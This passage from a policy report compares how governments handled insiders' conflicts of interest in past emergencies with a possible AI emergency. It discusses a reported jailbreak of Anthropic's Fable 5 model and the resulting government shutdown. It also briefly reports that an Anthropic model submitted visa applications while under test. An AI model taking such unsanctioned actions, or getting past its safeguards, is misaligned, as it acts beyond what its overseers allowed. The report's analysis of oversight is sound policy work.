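Section 710 also provides for an executive reserve. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172* describes it as a volunteer pool of industry executives whom the government could call into service. An agency with such a pool can train people and review their interests before a disaster rather than in the week after it. The reserve dates from the 1950s and seems to have been dormant for years.

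Most powers under the Act also lapse unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* describes a six-year extension that began in September 2019, so an agency could use section 710 now only under a later renewal.

### Henry Paulson's shares and waiver

Henry Paulson left his job as chief executive of Goldman Sachs in 2006 to become Treasury Secretary. He sold all his shares in the bank, worth almost $500 million, and promised to stay out of matters that involved it. As a regular government employee, he could defer the capital gains tax on the sale, which must have made selling much easier. At the 15% federal rate of the time, that tax might have been as much as about $70 million.

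His promise became a problem in September 2008, when the financial crisis threatened Goldman. On September 16 the government agreed to rescue AIG, an insurer that owed billions of dollars to Goldman and other banks. The next day, government ethics lawyers gave Paulson a waiver that let him work on matters involving Goldman. They reasoned that the government's need for him outweighed the concern that a reasonable person might question his impartiality.

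Because Paulson no longer had the shares, this came under a separate regulation on impartiality rather than section 208. That regulation covers former employers and lets an agency weigh its need for the person directly, a test that is much easier to meet in an emergency. If Paulson had kept his $500 million of stock, he would have needed a section 208 waiver, and it's hard to imagine anyone signing one.

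Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson's ethics waiver did not become widely known until August 2009, when the *New York Times* reported it. The newspaper also found that he had spoken to Goldman Sachs's chief executive about two dozen times in the week of the AIG rescue. Goldman eventually received $12.9 billion of the rescue money through AIG.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged most of those payments, and other banks were paid on similar terms, which weakens the appearance of a conflict. The rescue program's special inspector general criticized the New York Fed for its weak attempts to negotiate discounts and did not blame Paulson's ties to Goldman. Paulson had given up his financial stake before the crisis. His remaining ties were the calls and the friendships, the kind of connection that investors seemed to value in Geithner.

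### The Treasury's rules for rescue contractors

In October 2008 Congress gave the Treasury $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The Treasury needed asset managers, lawyers and accountants within weeks, and many of the firms that understood mortgage securities also owned them or worked for banks that did. Congress told the Treasury to deal with conflicts of interest, and it issued guidelines that month, an interim rule in January 2009 and a final rule in October 2011.

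The rules, in Part 31 of Title 31 of the federal regulations, bind contractors, whom section 208 does not cover. They work roughly as follows:

1. Before the Treasury hires a firm, the firm describes its interests. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires it to report its ties to related companies and anything else that could conflict with the work. If the job involves troubled assets, it also reports which kinds it owns or controls.
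2. If there is a conflict, the firm proposes a plan to limit it. The Treasury can approve the plan, grant a waiver or hire someone else.
3. The firm collects financial information from its "key individuals", meaning people who take a personal and substantial part in the work, including by giving advice. The information has to be about as detailed as a federal employee's confidential report.
4. Within ten business days of the start, the firm certifies that none of these people has a personal conflict, or that the Treasury has approved a plan or waiver for anyone who does. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the firm can rely on what its staff report unless it knows, or should know, that the information is false.
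5. By the same deadline, the firm certifies that each key individual has signed a promise to protect confidential information.
6. During the work, a firm that values or manages particular assets for the Treasury may not buy them from it. A firm that advises on a program to buy assets may not sell its own assets into that program. Firms must report new conflicts within five business days.
7. If a firm breaks the rules, the Treasury can impose the sanctions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Enforcement* (2013), which include rejecting the work. It can also end the contract.

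The rules exempt some administrative services. The U.S. Treasury's *COI Rule* explains that people who do this work often have no substantial authority over decisions, so the benefit would not justify the burden. When the Treasury issued the final rule, it noted in the Federal Register that TARP's chief compliance officer can waive conflicts under Part 31 but not the ordinary procurement rules on firms' conflicts.

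If HHS had had a similar rule in 2020, Slaoui would have been a key individual because he gave advice under the contract. Advanced Decision Vectors would have needed an approved plan or a waiver for his GlaxoSmithKline shares by about the start of June. HHS might have accepted the donation clause as the plan, but an official would have had to decide whether the clause dealt with the conflict.

The rules have weaknesses too. Key individuals can work for up to two weeks before their firm certifies anything, and the public does not see their holdings. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the rescue, reported in 2010 that the Treasury depended heavily on firms to identify and report their own conflicts. This is a serious limitation because a firm that wants to keep a contract has a reason to judge its own conflicts leniently.

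Part 31 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in early 2026, but it applies only to services under TARP. An agency responding to a different emergency would have to write its own version or put the same terms in its contracts.

### Kate Bingham and the UK Vaccine Taskforce

The UK chose Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, to lead its vaccine program in the same week that HHS announced Slaoui's appointment. She was a managing partner at SV Health Investors, which creates and invests in biotechnology companies. In *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2025), she described the job as a temporary, unpaid advisory post. The government held no open competition for the job. Bingham had known the prime minister, Boris Johnson, since university, and her husband was a Treasury minister.

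Bingham accepted on condition that she serve only six months and report directly to Johnson. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that her firm had just raised a new fund, and that investors could suspend it if she was not involved. So the government knew from the start that she would go back to the industry.

Between Bingham's offer on May 5 and her appointment letter on May 15, officials reviewed her company roles and SV's funds, and the Cabinet Office signed off the review. In the same period, she completed a detailed declaration, which she updated while she served, and left the board of Alchemab, an antibody company, and a University of Oxford advisory board. HHS took 12 days from its offer to the start of Slaoui's contract, so a proper review of interests need not take longer than hiring a consultant through a firm.

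SV agreed that none of its funds would invest in COVID-19 vaccine companies during Bingham's term. It also stopped a publicly listed trust it managed from buying or selling vaccine stocks during 2020 and for 12 months after she left. This hurt the trust, because investors compared its performance with a biotechnology index in which vaccine stocks had risen sharply. The freeze prevented SV from trading on what Bingham learned in government. However, the trust would have kept any vaccine shares it already owned, so a freeze, unlike a sale, does not remove an existing incentive.

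The limit on Bingham's authority to spend money was probably more important. Her taskforce recommended vaccines but could not pay for them. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), any investment above £150 million went to a committee in the business department and then to a panel of four ministers. The department cut the committee stage from about four weeks to seven to nine days, so the taskforce got quick decisions even though other people made them.

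The ministers had approved every vaccine contract put to them by December 8, 2020. The recommendations may have been good, or the ministers may not have known enough to challenge them, a doubt that also applies to Warp Speed's board. The auditors noted that the taskforce did not use a common scoring system to assess vaccines, which made its choices harder to compare. Officials replied that ministers had to decide as information arrived. This is reasonable, but a common score would have made favoritism easier to detect afterwards.

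The taskforce had about 202 full-time-equivalent staff, including about 80 from outside the civil service. The National Audit Office found that 38 people had registered at least one conflict of interest by December 2020, and the department said it shared the register with the taskforce's managers every week. That number suggests people were willing to declare their interests, but it doesn't show whether the department handled them well.

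The UK was much worse at disclosing advisers' interests to the public. Thacker (2020), in *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers*, reported that the government refused to release advisers' declarations to the BMJ, a medical journal. In September 2020, newspapers revealed that Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, owned about £600,000 of GlaxoSmithKline shares. He had led the company's research before joining the government, and he had helped to set up the taskforce and chaired its expert advisory board. In July the UK had agreed to buy 60 million doses of the Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline vaccine, the same candidate at issue in Slaoui's case. The government replied that ministers made the commercial decisions and Vallance had no input into them.

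John Bell, an Oxford professor who also advised the taskforce, held £773,000 of shares in Roche, which had sold the government £13.5 million of antibody tests. He said he had declared his interests and had no role in the purchase. When asked about his declarations, the business department replied that he belonged to the taskforce's expert advisory group, not the taskforce itself, although it had named him as a taskforce member in its own press release. Thacker could not check what either man had declared.

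These cases appear to conflict with Bingham's testimony that nobody in the taskforce was involved with a COVID-19 vaccine company. She may have meant only jobs and board seats, or she may not have counted the advisory board.

Bingham also faced questions about her interests. Pharmafile (2020) reported that a fund run by SV was due to receive £49 million from a state-funded investor, in a deal the firm had announced in July. When Goodwin raised the issue of the fund's stake in Alchemab, the department answered that Bingham had resigned from Alchemab and stepped away from SV, so she had no knowledge of Alchemab's operations or influence over them. This answer addressed her control but not her financial interest, because she was still a partner at SV and would share in its later success.

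The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its report on vaccines in April 2026. During the hearings, its lead lawyer described the checks on Bingham as "quite a robust conflict of interest process". In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett praised the taskforce's "excellent work" and recommended a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations for the next pandemic. The statement does not mention conflicts of interest and is best read as praise for the taskforce's results, so it gives little help in judging whether the safeguards worked.

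The inquiry took a much harsher view of how the government bought protective equipment. Officials had set up a "high priority lane" for suppliers recommended by ministers, members of Parliament and others, and treated these leads as more credible. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026) reports that the inquiry called this lane "misguided" and wanted a pool of officials trained in emergency procurement. The National Audit Office's *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* had already found that officials kept poor records of how they chose some suppliers and managed possible conflicts. During the same months, the government documented its choices much better when a small team with a named leader had to take each large purchase through a committee and a panel of ministers.

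### Deepwater Horizon

Slaoui and Bingham came from companies that might gain from an emergency, but during the Deepwater Horizon spill, the government needed help from BP, the company that had caused it. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil began to pour from BP's Macondo well, about 5,000 feet below the surface of the Gulf of Mexico.

The Coast Guard led the response, and federal law made BP pay for it. But BP and its contractors had the engineers, ships and underwater robots needed to reach the well, while the government had very few. BP's staff therefore stayed on the company payroll and designed the attempts to stop the leak, under federal supervision.

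BP had a large interest in how fast oil was escaping, because the Clean Water Act allowed a penalty of up to $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or $4,300 if the company had been grossly negligent. Officials' early public estimate was 5,000 barrels a day. Government scientists later put the flow at between 53,000 and 62,000, and a court eventually found that about 3.19 million barrels had reached the Gulf.

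| Amount spilled | Maximum penalty at $1,100 a barrel | Maximum penalty at $4,300 a barrel |
|---|---|---|
| 435,000 barrels (5,000 a day for 87 days) | $0.48 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 3.19 million barrels (the court's finding) | $3.5 billion | $13.7 billion |

So the low figure could have been worth almost $12 billion to BP, about 1,200 times the value of Slaoui's GlaxoSmithKline shares. BP kept repeating it in public although some of its internal estimates were much higher. In 2012 the company pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over the flow rate and agreed to pay $525 million to settle charges that it had misled investors. A jury later acquitted the former executive charged over the figures.

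The low estimate also made the engineering harder. In late May BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down. It failed, probably in part because the oil was flowing too fast. BP instead suspected damage inside the well, and that fear made both the company and the government more cautious about sealing it from the top.

Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, assembled a team from the national laboratories to check BP's work. Marcia McNutt, director of the US Geological Survey, led a separate group that measured the flow of oil. Early on, the government's scientists could do little more than watch and ask for data. Over the summer, they gained the knowledge and authority to question BP's plans and delay steps that worried them.

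Their work mattered most in July, when BP fitted a new cap and closed the well as a test. High pressure would have shown that the well was intact, and low pressure would have suggested that oil was leaking into the rock, where it could burst through the seabed. The reading was in between. BP wanted to keep the well shut, while some of the government's scientists wanted to reopen it. Paul Hsieh, a Geological Survey hydrologist, worked overnight from a phone photo of the data and found that an intact well could explain the reading if the reservoir had lost more pressure than expected. Officials kept the cap closed, and the well never leaked into the Gulf again.

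BP turned out to be right about this, but after the dispute over the flow rate, officials had no good reason to take its word. Hsieh's analysis gave them independent grounds for accepting the company's advice.

The Energy Department also had an insider, Steven Koonin, an under secretary who had been BP's chief scientist. He stayed out of the response. His absence probably did little harm, because he was a physicist who had worked on long-term energy strategy, not deepwater wells. Excluding the engineers who had designed the Macondo well would have done far more harm, so the government kept using them and checked their work.

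The presidential commission on the spill reported in January 2011 that the government had been unprepared to oversee BP's work at the well. It also found that its oversight improved as the scientists gained experience and authority.

### The safeguards compared

| Case | Who paid the insiders | What they kept | Main safeguards | What inquiries found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar-a-year men | Usually their companies | Jobs, salaries and often shares | A 1917 ban on helping to award contracts to oneself; in the 1940s, no decisions that directly affected one's own company | The Truman Committee found bias toward industry's views |
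| Defense Production Act appointees in the 1950s | Usually their companies | Jobs, salaries and shares | From 1955, written certification, published interests and limits on policy-making | The Celler subcommittee found executives shaping policy for their own industries |
| Henry Paulson | The Treasury | Personal ties to Goldman, but no shares | Sale of shares and recusal, until the 2008 waiver | Criticism of the AIG payments, but no finding that he favored Goldman |
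| TARP contractors | The Treasury | Other clients and investments, within limits | Disclosure before hiring, certification, trading limits and sanctions | The Treasury relied heavily on firms to report their own conflicts |
| Kate Bingham | Nobody in government | Her partnership at SV | Review before appointment, a trading freeze, and approval of spending by ministers | Praise for the taskforce's results |
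| BP's engineers | BP | Their jobs, and BP's interest in a low flow estimate | Federal supervision and independent measurements | The government was unprepared at first, but its oversight improved |

Governments usually wrote conflict-of-interest rules after their emergency programs had begun. Congress restricted unpaid advisers four months after the United States entered the First World War, and added disclosure duties to the Defense Production Act five years after passing it. The Treasury issued its interim rule more than three months after TARP began. The UK avoided this delay with Bingham because the business department already had a process for checking conflicts and could apply it in days.

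Officials also repeatedly separated advising from decision-making. This protected the public best when the people involved in the decisions could check the advice themselves, as Chu's scientists eventually could. It is less clear how much it protected the public in the UK, where ministers approved every vaccine contract.

None of the inquiries measured how much the conflicts changed decisions. Their strongest evidence of harm concerns aluminum in 1941 and the flow of oil in 2010, when officials relied on a company for a figure it had an incentive to misstate. The government needed its own estimate in both cases, because better disclosure of individuals' shareholdings would not have corrected the company's figure.

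## How would the conflict differ in an AI emergency?

A government could face the same problem in an AI emergency, when an AI system or its misuse threatens serious harm and officials must act within days or weeks. The people who know the most capable AI models best usually work for the companies that build them, known as frontier developers. Those companies, and any staff who own shares in them, would gain or lose from the government's response.

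The US government had an early test of this in June 2026. On June 9 the developer Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its restricted Mythos model with extra safeguards against use in hacking. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11.

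The rest happened within hours, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 1 p.m. the next day, by Anthropic's account, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It did not, and early that evening the government sent an order requiring a license before any foreign national could use them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both off for everyone.

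### Who has the expertise?

Some AI experts work outside the frontier developers. In an emergency, a government might need knowledge of the model involved and its safeguards, access to its weights and logs, the ability to run it or shut it down, and general research skill.

A model's developers know what they trained it on, which safeguards they added and which faults they have tried to fix. Outsiders would struggle to replace that knowledge, but they can find faults without it. Amazon's researchers found the Fable jailbreak within about two days of the release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found several of the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic list in their reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

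Outsiders can also judge how serious a fault is. Anthropic showed Amazon's findings to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She needed no inside knowledge of Fable to form this view, although officials had some reason to want another opinion because Anthropic had chosen her.

The developer has much more control over weights and logs. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and logs record what it has done. Both usually stay on computers that the developer owns or rents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested. The department could look at the applications it received, but it would presumably have needed Anthropic's logs to find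 out why the model sent them and whether it had done anything similar elsewhere.

Shutting a model down takes little skill, but few organizations can do it. After the June order, Anthropic carried out the shutdown itself, though the cloud companies that host its models could presumably have done it too. If a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy.

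A poorly designed order can also block access for the people who might fix the fault. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, even those working in the United States. Two weeks later, the government exempted them for Mythos 5 in a letter that did not address Fable 5.

A government could easily afford to test frontier models even if it could not afford to build them. Running a model for independent tests requires secure computers, but far fewer than training one does. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an adequate US testing center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up. By comparison, Anthropic has about $800 billion of computing commitments, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files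 Its S-1* (2026).

Outsiders are weakest when dealing with models that developers have held back from general release. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos to just 12 launch partners, and later to about 40 more software companies. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a presidential order of June 2 that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. But the process is voluntary, and a model can cause trouble before that period begins, while the developer is still testing it, as happened with the visa applications.

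General research skill is much more widespread. Universities train many of the people the developers hire, and academics can study jailbreaks and model behavior on systems with public weights. Some former lab staff work for governments, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and is head of AI safety at the US government's testing center.

Pay makes it harder to recruit more people like him. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion when the company went public in November. That averages about $44 million each, although a few very large holdings probably pull the average up. Most career federal salaries stop at around $200,000 a year, less than 1/200 of that average. But people that rich can afford to take a government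 salary.

The premise that developers hold the needed expertise is therefore about half right. Officials need a developer's cooperation to read its logs or shut down its model, but they can demand that without giving its staff government jobs. They can hire people with general research skills elsewhere if they are willing to pay. But detailed knowledge of one company's model would be hard to find outside it, particularly if the company has not released the model.

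### The US and UK institutes

The US center, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer also counts a federal loan, which brings this year's total to about $15 million, and says the UK institute has almost six times as much. The two comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

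| | US center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan this year | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Small, but technically strong | More than three times as many |
| Leadership | No permanent director since July 2026 | An interim director from the UK's communications intelligence agency, as of mid-2026 |
| Vulnerabilities credited in the reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
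| Power to make developers act | None | None |

The vulnerability counts are weaker evidence than they look, because developers decide what goes into their reports and the US center may have told them about faults in private. But the budget gap is real. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that an adequate US center would need $67 million to $155 million a year, and the UK institute's budget is already in that range. The US center has $10 million, about what Anthropic took in every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports.

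The center has also struggled to keep a leader. Collin Burns, a well-regarded expert and former Anthropic researcher, was willing to leave industry to become director. Transformer reports that the White House removed him in April after four days, partly because of its hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent institute, became acting head.

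In June the government seems to have made little use of its own experts. The center appears to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Fall was among those briefed on its capabilities. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among senior officials, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. The same month, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. According to ABC News, officials have since asked staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear this could lead the center to soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters hope the change will bring the center more prominence and money.

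More money for the government's own scientists would help, and members of Congress have discussed sums from $20 million to $100 million a year. But money would not make officials listen to those scientists. Officials who prefer to ask executives they already know will get advice from people with conflicts of interest, however good the government's scientists are.

### Why vaccines are an imperfect guide

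A frontier developer's model may well cause an AI emergency, whereas GlaxoSmithKline did not cause the pandemic. That puts the developer closer to BP's position in the Deepwater Horizon spill. Officials would need to ask whether the company had made a mistake, and an honest answer could drive away customers or lead to lawsuits.

In June, Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that other models could do the same things, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems. Moussouris's view suggests that the company may have been right. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident". According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to cooperate and that the administration then issued the order reluctantly. Officials couldn't settle the dispute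 by taking Anthropic's word, because the company would have had a reason to play down the jailbreak even if it had revealed a serious flaw.

Mistakes are also harder to spot after an AI emergency. Clinical trials exposed the weakness of the Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline vaccine, regardless of Slaoui's opinion of it. If officials suspend an AI model and nothing bad happens, nobody can easily tell whether they prevented a disaster or overreacted, so an adviser's bias could go unnoticed permanently.

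Secrecy makes this worse. HHS announced its vaccine awards, so outsiders could at least compare the sums. The government did not publish the June order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that it was unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected that the order was linked to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied any link.

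One vaccine contract was small compared with the rest of GlaxoSmithKline's business, but a frontier developer may depend on a few models. Herrera and Nolan called the June restrictions an "existential threat" to Anthropic, which was competing with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. With so few companies at the frontier, an order against one can greatly affect the others.

A government order against one AI company can help its competitors by sending them customers, or hurt them by making similar orders more likely. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first, and another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Mayer Brown warned that the government's legal reasoning could apply to any company selling AI through the cloud. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to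 release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to the same kind of order.

Some of the companies also own stakes in others. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors and its largest revenue counterparties, according to PitchBook (2026), and Google also builds frontier models. If Anthropic's models were suspended, a Google shareholder could therefore gain through Google's own AI business and lose through its stake in Anthropic. An official who sold Anthropic shares and bought Google or Amazon shares would still have a conflict.

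Finally, the government might have much less time to check an insider's interests than the ten days UK officials spent checking Kate Bingham's. In June 2026, only about a day passed between Jassy's call with Bessent and the shutdown.

### Shares, vesting and loyalty

Slaoui could have sold his GlaxoSmithKline shares within days. AI staff may find it much harder to get rid of a conflict, even if they want to.

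Developers often pay staff partly in equity that vests only if they stay for a set time. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI safety in September 2026 after four months, told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Someone who left for a government job at the same point would lose just as much. The company could let the equity keep vesting during government service, but that person would then have a growing stake in the company, and for a regular federal employee this might count as an illegal supplement to salary.

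Vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell too, because the owner has to find a buyer and often needs the company's permission. The $15,000 exemption from section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, covers only publicly traded stock. An adviser with a tiny private holding could therefore have a conflict and no quick way to end it.

A stock market listing only partly solves this problem, because insiders usually sign lock-up agreements that stop them from selling for a time. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's non-founder directors, officers and current and former staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth about $26 billion, out of the $232 billion that employees reportedly held. Insiders and investors could sell another 303 million shares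 from December 15, the same number from January 5, and more in stages over the following year.

Those dates could matter in an emergency. An adviser whose shares unlock in two weeks has a reason to want any suspension delayed until then. The underwriters of a listing can often release someone early, so a government could ask them to let a new official sell. But an official who expects the price to rise may not want to sell.

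Share prices can also move quickly without government action. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed that Friday at $88.30. A holding worth $5 million at the opening price would have lost more than $1 million by then.

An adviser who owns no shares might still have a conflict, because section 208 also covers people who are on leave from a company or have agreed to return to it. Someone who has resigned and only hopes to go back has no such agreement, but might still want to avoid angering a future employer, especially in an industry with so few of them.

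Some ties to a company have no cash value. Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus for its listing, describes a class of shares that gives employees votes on a limited set of matters but no economic rights. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who can choose most of the board. An engineer at Anthropic may therefore feel like a part-owner with a say in how the company is run.

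Belief may be an insider's strongest tie to an AI developer, and selling every share would not change it. Many people join a developer because they think advanced AI is dangerous and their company will handle it better than its rivals. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat competitors, but he described "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that can help to justify pushing ahead. An adviser who shares that outlook might honestly oppose suspending Anthropic's model because they think a less careful company would take the lead, and they could be right.

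### One adviser and two suspensions

Suppose a regular federal employee advises on AI emergencies and owns $5 million of stock in developer A, a public company worth $1 trillion. A model from its rival, developer B, appears to be helping criminals attack hospitals. The adviser has to recommend whether to suspend the model.

The immediate effect on A's sales would be worth little to the adviser. If B's revenue matches Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026, a four-week suspension of all B's products would cost it about $5.1 billion. If half of that went to A, and A kept all of it as profit, the adviser's share would be about $13,000.

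Investors' expectations could matter much more. They might think B's customers would stay with A for years, or they might expect the government to treat A the same way next. A week later, A's model shows the same fault, and the adviser has to make a recommendation about that too. The percentages below are guesses, but they show how the incentives compare:

| Decision | Change in A's shares | Effect on the adviser | Who else could gain |
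|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend B's model, and investors expect A to keep the customers | +5% | +$250,000 | A's other shareholders and B's other rivals |
| Suspend B's model, and investors expect A to be next | −5% | −$250,000 | Makers of weaker models that the government is not worried about |
| Suspend A's model | −20% | −$1,000,000 | B, if its model is back in use, and A's other rivals |

Section 208 would very probably cover the adviser's part in both decisions. Developer A is not a party to the order against B, but if the two compete closely, the order has a real chance of affecting A's value. The statute covers possible losses as well as gains, so it can apply even if nobody knows whether A's shares would rise or fall. That uncertainty does make it harder to guess which way the adviser would lean.

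The adviser would therefore need to sell the shares, get a waiver or stay out of both matters. An appointing official might just be able to sign a waiver for the decision about B, because the effect is indirect and could go either way. A waiver for the advice about A would be much harder to justify, because the official would have to find that a possible $1 million loss was too small to seem likely to affect that advice.

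Recusal would probably do little harm in B's case, because the adviser knows A's systems, not B's, and a good government scientist could study the evidence about as well. But the conflict is largest in A's case, where the adviser may be the only person in government who knows how the model's safeguards work and whether engineers could fix the fault without shutting everything down.

An AI adviser's most valuable knowledge may be about the product they should stay away from. Warp Speed had less of this problem because Slaoui's main asset was his general experience developing vaccines.

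Officials may also be unable to separate the two decisions. If they have to choose which model to suspend first, or set one safety standard for both, an adviser who stays out of A's case also has to stay out of B's.

Officials could still question A's engineers as representatives of the company, and everyone at the meeting would know whose interests they represented. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days of the June order, and the talks did not require giving any of them a government role. But the government would still need someone who could tell when an answer was incomplete, and it might not have anyone if the adviser had stepped aside.

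### Could commercial interest favor caution?

Financial interests may sometimes push insiders to emphasize the danger from their own company's models, rather than play it down as in the example. A disaster could ruin a developer, and employees with most of their wealth in the company would lose a lot. Lock-ups strengthen this incentive, since staff who cannot sell before a disaster have to share the loss.

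But shareholders' interest in safety has a limit, because they can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose suspending A's model would cut the share price by 20%, while a disaster would wipe it out. An adviser who cared only about the shares would oppose suspension unless the chance of disaster was above 20%. If a disaster could kill thousands of people, most of the public would want the model off at a far lower risk.

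Amazon's behavior in June is better evidence that a financial stake does not determine advice. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, yet it told the government about a fault in Anthropic's new model. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials. But Amazon had other interests, since it sells cloud services to many companies and public bodies that would suffer if hacking became easier. It also may not have expected such a drastic response. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also raised concerns about the hacking abilities of other developers' models.

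Companies can also benefit from talk of danger. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it was using safety fears to get rules that would suit it. The June order is some evidence against this theory, because government alarm about AI seriously damaged Anthropic. But the order doesn't refute the theory, since a company can seek regulation and end up with rules that hurt it.

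Anthropic's position on slowing down is consistent with both real concern and self-interest. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that most of the company's plans for pacing development depend on the whole industry taking part. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, whereas a general slowdown might preserve its lead. An insider from such a company could sincerely recommend a pause for everyone and still resist one that applied only to their own employer.

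Coxon's warning is harder to explain by financial interest. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, and he had given up equity to leave. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which could benefit from bad publicity for Anthropic. But his warning that the whole industry might cause human extinction was a poor way to promote OpenAI.

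An adviser with a stake in a rival could err in the other direction and recommend a suspension that the evidence does not justify, which would also do harm. Anthropic had given Mythos to its first partners so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before hackers found them. After the June order, the government took two weeks to let a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5.

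## How have governments handled the interests of AI insiders so far?

No government appears to have put an AI insider in charge of an emergency program yet. Most cases so far involve ordinary policy posts or part-time advisory jobs, where officials had weeks or months to deal with a person's interests. These cases are still useful, because a government that accepts a conflict when it has time to address it will probably accept one in a crisis too.

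### David Sacks and the White House waivers

The venture capitalist David Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which has invested in hundreds of technology companies. In December 2024 Donald Trump chose him as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, usually called the AI and crypto czar. He served as a special government employee while remaining a partner at Craft.

The government seems to have shaped the job around what Sacks wanted to keep. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that the role had shrunk because he did not want to divest from Craft or become a full-time employee. Sacks wrote that he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Slaoui had also set terms before taking his job. But Sacks was a federal employee, so section 208 applied to him, and he needed a waiver to work on matters that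 affected his investments.

White House counsel David Warrington signed the waiver for crypto on March 5, 2025. The White House posted a memo about Sacks's AI holdings on June 13, and Axios (2025) reported from it that he was apparently selling his stakes in AI model developers and large cloud companies. Together, the memos and later reporting give this picture:

| | Sold | Kept | Still unclear |
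|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | More than $200 million held by Sacks and Craft, at least $85 million of it his own | Stakes in private crypto companies, held through Craft, worth under 3.8% of his total investments | Whether he finished three sales that were under way in March 2025 |
| AI | Holdings including Amazon, Meta, xAI and the chip company Groq | With Craft, more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI | What his share of those investments was worth |

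*David Sacks and Craft Ventures Sell $200,000,000 Worth of Crypto-Related Investments* (Dolor, 2025) lists Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana among the assets sold, along with shares in the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood. As a special government employee, Sacks could not defer capital gains tax on the sales, whereas Paulson had deferred it on his Goldman Sachs shares.

### The reasoning in the crypto waiver

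Warrington accepted that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments. He granted the waiver because Sacks's remaining crypto holdings were a small part of his wealth and therefore, in the statute's words, "not so substantial" as to seem likely to affect his work.

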